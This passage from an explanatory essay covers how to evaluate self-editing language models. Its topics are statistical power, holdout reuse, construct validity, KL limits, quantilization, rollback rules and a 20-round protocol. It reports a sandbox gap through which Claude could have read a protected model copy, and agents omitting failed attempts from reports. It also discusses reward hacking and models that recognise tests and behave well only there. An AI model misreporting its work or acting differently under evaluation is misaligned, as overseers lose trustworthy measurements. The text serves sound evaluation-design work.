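Here δ is the smallest gain that matters and s is the standard deviation of the paired differences. Setting z₁ to 1.96 allows a 5% chance of seeing an effect where there is none, and setting z₂ to 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a gain of size δ. If each model answers each question once, and only one model is right on a quarter of the questions, s is about 0.5. Detecting a gain of 3 percentage points then takes 2.8² × 0.25 / 0.03², or about 2,180 questions.

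A loop that runs 20 such tests has 20 chances of a false alarm. Dividing the 5% among them raises z₁ to 3.02:

| Gain to detect | One test | Each of 20 tests |
|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 19,600 | 37,300 |
| 3 points | 2,180 | 4,150 |
| 5 points | 785 | 1,490 |
| 10 points | 196 | 373 |

Having each model answer every question several times lowers s, which reduces these numbers. Fan and colleagues did this in their outside check, but the standard error was still 1.2 points, so the check could reliably detect only gains above about 3.4 points.

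The formula is valid only if nobody changes the test after seeing the results. Someone who adds questions until the gain looks significant, or switches to a benchmark where the edit did better, is again selecting for luck. Fixing the rules in advance, as Kundu did, prevents this and takes little effort. Outsiders can rely on such rules only if the researcher deposits a dated copy with someone else.

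A significant gain can still come entirely from the search rather than the editor's skill. Running the same search with random edits checks for this but roughly doubles the compute. Simpler explanations also need controls, such as Kundu's test of how much of a gain came from temperature alone.

Reports should also include runs chosen by a fixed rule before the search, as Ling and colleagues did with six runs per benchmark. If the standard deviation across runs is 20 points, the average of six has a standard error of about 8 points, so it only roughly estimates a typical run's score.

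### Reusing a hidden test

Even a hidden test reveals some information about its data each time it returns a score. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015) demonstrated this in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*. They generated cases with 10,000 random attributes and random labels, so no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%. A simulated analyst kept attributes that seemed to predict the label in both the practice data and the hidden data, then combined 500 of them into a classifier. It scored above 63% on the 10,000 hidden cases.

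Their remedy is a program called Thresholdout, which stands between the analyst and the hidden data:

1. The analyst submits a candidate, and the program scores it on both the practice and the hidden data.
2. If the two scores differ by less than a threshold, say 4 points plus some random noise, the program returns the practice score, which the analyst already knew.
3. If they differ by more, the program returns the hidden score with noise added and deducts one from a fixed budget.
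4. When the budget runs out, the program stops answering.

In the experiment with random labels, this kept the classifier from overfitting to the hidden data. The formal guarantee requires much more data. Suppose a developer wants 100 scores that are all within 5 points of the truth with 95% confidence, and sets a budget of ten. The theorem requires about 55 million hidden questions. Using a fresh set for each score would take about 166,000 questions in total, and the reusable set needs fewer questions only beyond roughly 30,000 scores. Dwork and colleagues write that the values in their proof aren't meant for direct use, and their experiment used less demanding ones.

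*Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (2019) gives a later bound on the error, which is also loose. The bound is never smaller than the threshold divided by √β, where β is the accepted chance of failure. With a threshold of 4 points and 95% confidence, that minimum is about 18 points, however large the hidden set is. Real errors may be far smaller, but the evidence for Thresholdout's reliability at this scale comes more from experiments than from proof.

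#### One bit per round

A simpler method from the same paper by Dwork and colleagues suits a tuning loop better. The hidden test returns only "pass" or "fail", so 20 rounds of results can lead the loop to at most about a million different candidates (2²⁰). The test needs enough questions that probably none of these candidates would score more than 5 points too high by luck. By a standard bound, 3,510 questions are enough for 95% confidence. If the test returned the exact number of right answers each time, the same argument would require about 41,000.

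This works only if no other information about the hidden questions reaches the loop. Showing the editor a few failed examples would break the guarantee.

#### The Ladder and limited submissions

Some competitions need to publish scores. *The Ladder* describes a way to do so that reveals little:

1. The program scores each new submission on the hidden questions.
2. If the score beats the previous best by more than a fixed step, the program publishes it, rounded to a multiple of the step.
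3. Otherwise it publishes the previous best again.

With a step of 2 points and a best score of 60%, a submission that gets 61.3% still shows 60%, and one that gets 62.7% shows 62%.

Kaggle instead limits how often people can submit and, to some extent, how precisely it reports scores. It also keeps a second part of the test data for the final ranking. That protects the final ranking but not the public one. Suppose a test has 2,000 yes-or-no questions, and someone submits 1,000 sets of random answers. They reverse every set that scores below 50%, then take a majority vote among all the sets. The result scores about 71% on those questions and 50% on any others. The Ladder would return the same number for nearly all of these submissions, revealing almost nothing. Under an attack designed to inflate scores, *The Ladder* reports only a small bias for its own method, while Kaggle's method rapidly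 became less accurate as submissions increased.

The Ladder gives an accurate figure only for the best submission so far, and one person with many accounts can weaken it. According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of questions needed for a given accuracy grows in proportion to the number of accounts. Parallel tuning runs that share their results act like multiple accounts, so 24 of them could need 24 times as many questions as one run.

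A private test also has to stay hidden from the editor. Kundu let Claude run code in a sandbox that at first blocked only the project's folder, so Claude could have read an unmodified copy of one of the models under study elsewhere on the computer. Kundu noticed this while preparing a later experiment, blocked the rest of the home folder, and found no sign in the logs that Claude had read any such files. Marasini and colleagues calculate scores from a tamper-evident log rather than the editor's own account, which would also help with agents that leave failed attempts out of their reports.

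### Several tests and several traits

None of these precautions helps if the judge scores nonsense above sensible answers. To guard against this, the developer needs evidence of construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the trait it is meant to measure.

*Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 language-model benchmarks, breaks construct validity into parts that developers can check separately. One part is content validity, which means that the tasks cover all the important aspects of the trait. A creativity test that ignores usefulness lacks content validity, and developers can see this before running it. The review also found that only about 16% of the studies used statistical methods to compare models, so many published gains have not been checked against chance.

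Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed the classic check in 1959, which is to measure several traits, each by several methods, and look at all the correlations together. Two tests of the same trait should agree even when their methods differ (convergent validity), and tests of different traits should agree less, even when their methods are the same (discriminant validity). *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) applies both conditions to benchmarks. For example, if MATH, FrontierMath and AIME 2024 all measure mathematical reasoning, models that do well on one should tend to do well on the others.

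In a tuning loop, the useful correlations are between changes in scores. Suppose a developer makes 40 different edits and measures how much each one changes creativity and factual accuracy, first with a language model as the judge and then with people. These invented results would support the creativity score:

| | Creativity, model judge | Accuracy, model judge | Creativity, people |
|---|---|---|---|
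| Accuracy, model judge | 0.25 | | |
| Creativity, people | **0.65** | 0.10 | |
| Accuracy, people | 0.10 | **0.60** | 0.20 |

The figures in bold compare the same trait across two methods, and they are the largest in the table. An edit that the model judge considers more creative usually seems more creative to people too. These results would not support the score:

| | Creativity, model judge | Accuracy, model judge | Creativity, people |
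|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, model judge | 0.80 | | |
| Creativity, people | **0.15** | 0.12 | |
| Accuracy, people | 0.10 | **0.20** | 0.25 |

The model judge's two scores rise and fall together, but neither closely matches people's ratings. The judge is probably responding to something else, such as length or confident wording.

Correlations don't measure the average change, so the first table supports a real gain only if the chosen edit also raised both creativity scores. They are also imprecise. With 40 edits, a correlation of 0.65 has a 95% interval from about 0.42 to 0.80, and having three people rate 50 answers from each edited model would take 6,000 ratings per trait. A fault such as looping can make every correlation high, so the developer should repeat the check after the easy repairs, on edits like the ones the tuning loop is now proposing.

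#### Transfer tasks and altered questions

A transfer task uses a kind of problem the loop never practised. Yao compared two edits to the same eight-billion-weight model, both designed using mathematics alone:

| | School mathematics | Programming |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 12.5% | 33.5% |
| Edit without protection for normal reasoning | 88.3% | 25.6% |
| Edit with protection | 85.2% | 84.2% |

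A loop that tested only mathematics would have chosen the first edit, which made the model worse at programming. The gap in mathematics scores, 88.3% versus 85.2%, could easily be chance on 128 questions, while the gap in programming is very large. But once the loop uses programming scores to choose edits, programming becomes another practice task, and the developer needs a new transfer task.

Altered questions test for memorised answers and tricks tied to a format. If a model has learned one good list for the Divergent Association Task, the examiner can ask for ten unrelated words that all begin with "s". When asking for uses of a brick, the examiner can specify that it is made of ice, which rules out most standard answers. Marasini and colleagues similarly regenerate each network in their benchmark from new random numbers and rearrange its internal parts, so an editor can't rely on having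 seen where a fault was.

Altering a question can also make it harder, so the original model has to answer the altered questions too. If the original and tuned models both lose 10 points, the tuning didn't cause the drop.

### Limits on how hard to push

Early stopping keeps the version that does best on a check the loop doesn't optimise, and discards later versions. That check has to track the trait more closely than the optimised score does. If the same biased judge marks the validation questions, validation results will keep rising along with the optimised score.

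It is also hard to tell whether a decline will last. Some of the runs Ling and colleagues recorded performed worse than the original model before recovering, so stopping at the first drop would have missed their later gains. Waiting for several bad results in a row avoids this, but gives lasting damage more time to accumulate.

A limit on KL divergence restricts how far the tuned model's answers can move from the original's. Gao and colleagues found that, at a given KL divergence, a KL penalty during reinforcement learning gave no better true score than stopping early. A limit can also fail to stop tuning from favoring rare answers with extreme scores. If tuning raises an answer's probability from one in a million to 1%, the KL divergence is only about 0.08. If a flawed judge gives that answer 1,000 points more than the others, the average score rises by 10 points. Kwa and colleagues prove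 that if the judge's errors have heavy enough tails, tuning can produce a very high score with almost no KL divergence and no improvement in the trait.

Developers can also combine several reward models, for instance by taking the lowest of their scores for each answer. Coste and colleagues (2023) found that this removed nearly all overoptimisation in their best-of-n experiments. Eisenstein and colleagues (2023) found that it helped but did not prevent reward hacking, because the models often made the same mistakes. Suppose each model's error has a standard deviation of 3 points, and the part of the error that all the models share has a standard deviation of 2 points. Averaging five models lowers the overall standard deviation only to 2.2 points, and adding more models that share this error cannot bring it below 2.

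#### Choosing at random from the best edits

Quantilization, which Jessica Taylor introduced in 2016, avoids always choosing the highest score. The program draws many edits from a familiar source, ranks them, and picks one at random from the top fraction q. Whatever the source, no edit becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was before. For any kind of harm, therefore,

expected cost after selection ≤ (1/q) × expected cost before selection

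If 1 edit in 1,000 uses a shortcut, a random pick from the top-scoring 10% of edits (q = 10%) uses it at most 1% of the time, compared with up to 63% for the best of 1,000. The random pick also raises the score less. If scores follow a bell curve, it averages 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 3.24 for the best of 1,000.

The bound is of little use if harmful edits are already common, because ten times their rate may reach 100%. It also weakens over repeated rounds. With a 1% risk of a shortcut per round, the chance of at least one in 20 rounds is about 18%, if the source of edits stays the same. In self-modification it may not, since each kept edit can change the system that produces the next ones. If harm arises only from a combination of 20 edits, the multiplier is 10²⁰ instead of 10, so the bound guarantees nothing.

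### Rolling back harmful edits

A retention test checks abilities that the edit was not meant to change, and the program needs a rule for what to do with the result. The rule in Yao's method keeps an edit only if it meets three conditions:

- The average paired gain on validation questions reaches a minimum.
- The gain divided by its standard error, z, reaches a minimum.
- The score on the retention questions falls by no more than a set amount.

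If any condition fails, the program restores the weights it saved before the edit. It rejected one edit to the model GLM-Z1-9B that raised the model's score on hard mathematics by 7.2 points but worsened its shorter answers to school mathematics and programming questions.

The rule is sound, but Yao's settings are lax for a long series of edits. The minimum z is between 0.5 and 1.0, and an edit with no real effect reaches 0.5 about 31% of the time and 1.0 about 16% of the time. Each edit is also allowed to lose up to 3 to 5 points, so losses can add up unless the program compares every version with the original.

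Yao's ten-round experiment is weak evidence that the rule stops gradual damage. Accuracy on the worst-performing group of images ended at 7.5% with the rule and 7.0% without it, both so low that there was little accuracy left to lose.

Small retention tests can also miss harm. On 128 questions, if the change in score per question has a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error of the average change is 4.4 points. An edit with a true loss of 6 points would then show a loss of 3 points or less about a quarter of the time. The program should instead accept an edit only if the data rule out a loss larger than the limit.

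Checking each edit separately can also reject useful ones. Yao damaged the weights of an image network and tested it on distorted images. Repairing the weights showed no gain until another edit had adjusted the network to the distortion. In that order, the two edits raised accuracy from 16.7% to 32.0%. A loop that tried the weight repair first would have rejected it.

#### Human approval

Fan and colleagues want a person to approve every new version a model makes of itself. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026), an article by the outlet's automated newsroom, quotes their condition that each version be "evaluated, for safety as well as for the task". It also points out that their paper measures only accuracy and whether the model finishes its answers.

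An edit written as a few lines of code is easy to read and undo, but reading it won't show how it changes a model's stories. A reviewer who sees only the scores can add little to an automatic rule. The reviewer needs to read a random sample of answers, see the rejected edits as well as the accepted one, and be free to say no without proving harm.

### A protocol for 20 rounds

Suppose a developer wants to make a small language model more creative. The practice score is the share of answers that a panel of three different language models rates as both original and usable. Each prompt combines an object, a purpose and a constraint, so the developer can generate as many as needed.

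Before the first round, the developer gives the evaluation rules to an outside party and finds the prompt and temperature at which the unedited model does best. The unedited model with those settings is the baseline for every later comparison. In a pilot study, people rate answers produced at increasing distances from the baseline, measured as the square root of the KL divergence (√KL). The developer uses their ratings to set a limit on √KL.

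| When | Test | What the result decides |
|---|---|---|
| Every round | 12 edits on the same 300 practice prompts | Which edit goes forward |
| Every round | That edit and the current version on 4,150 new prompts | Whether the gain is real; the edit needs at least 2.35 points |
| Every round | Five retention tests of 3,200 questions each, compared with the original | Whether to roll back; the data must rule out a loss of more than 3 points on each |
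| Every round | Distance from the original (√KL) | Whether tuning has reached the limit and must stop |
| Rounds 5, 10, 15 and 20 | 400 blind comparisons by people with the version from the previous check | Whether to continue; people must prefer the new version at least 220 times |
| Rounds 5, 10, 15 and 20 | 100 answers to each of 20 prompts | Whether to return to the previous check because variety has fallen |
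| Once, at the end | New kinds of creative task, written by other people and rated by people | Whether the developer may claim a gain in creativity |
| Once, at the end | The same loop with random edits, and several runs chosen in advance | Whether the editor deserves the credit, and what a typical run achieves |
| Before use | Review by a person outside the project | Whether anyone may use the model |

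The 2.35-point threshold is about three standard errors. A useless edit passes it about once in 800 tries, so the chance that at least one passes in 20 rounds is about 2.5%. An edit with a real gain of 3 points passes 80% of the time. The retention tests need 3,200 questions each because an edit has to pass all five. With 1,700 questions, a harmless edit would pass each test 80% of the time, but all five only about a third of the time if the results were independent. With 3,200, it passes all five about 81% of the time.

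In round 7, say, the best of the 12 edits gains 6 points on practice prompts and 2.1 on the new ones, and the program discards it. In round 8 another edit gains 3.4 points on the new prompts, but its factual accuracy is 2 points below the original's. With a standard error of 0.9, the true loss could be as large as 3.5 points, so the program rolls this edit back. By round 10 the practice score has risen 8 points since round 5, but people prefer the newer version in only 196 of 400 comparisons. Tuning stops and the developer returns to the version from round 5. The three judges are apparently rewarding something that people don't value.

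This design takes about 580,000 model answers, not counting the random-edit control, and more than half of them are for retention. That is feasible for a model with 800 million weights that writes short answers. For a large model that reasons at length, the developer would have to run fewer rounds or settle for detecting only larger gains.

#### What would still get through

The retention tests cover five abilities, and an edit could damage one they don't cover. They can also easily miss rare failures. If an edit makes the model give dangerous advice in 1 of every 10,000 conversations, a test with 3,200 questions has a 27% chance of including at least one case. The tests would not detect damage that appears only after weeks of use or after someone fine-tunes the model again.

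The people who compare answers can share a bias with the model judges. Both may favor a striking invention that would never work, and someone would have to build it to find out.

A model that recognises tests is a harder problem, because every step of the protocol depends on the model behaving the same way in tests as it does elsewhere. Needham and colleagues (2025) asked models to tell evaluation transcripts from ordinary use. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1.0 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92. A model can exploit this ability without planning to. If an edit happens to make the model careful and inventive only on prompts that look like tests, the edit will pass every automatic check. The people comparing answers will approve of it too, because they see only test answers.

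Developers can reduce the risk that tuning improves a model's behavior only on tests by mixing test prompts with real requests, used with permission, and comparing the model's answers to the two. This works only if the model can't tell which are which. Asking the model whether it noticed a test isn't a reliable check, because after tuning it may still recognize tests but no longer say so.
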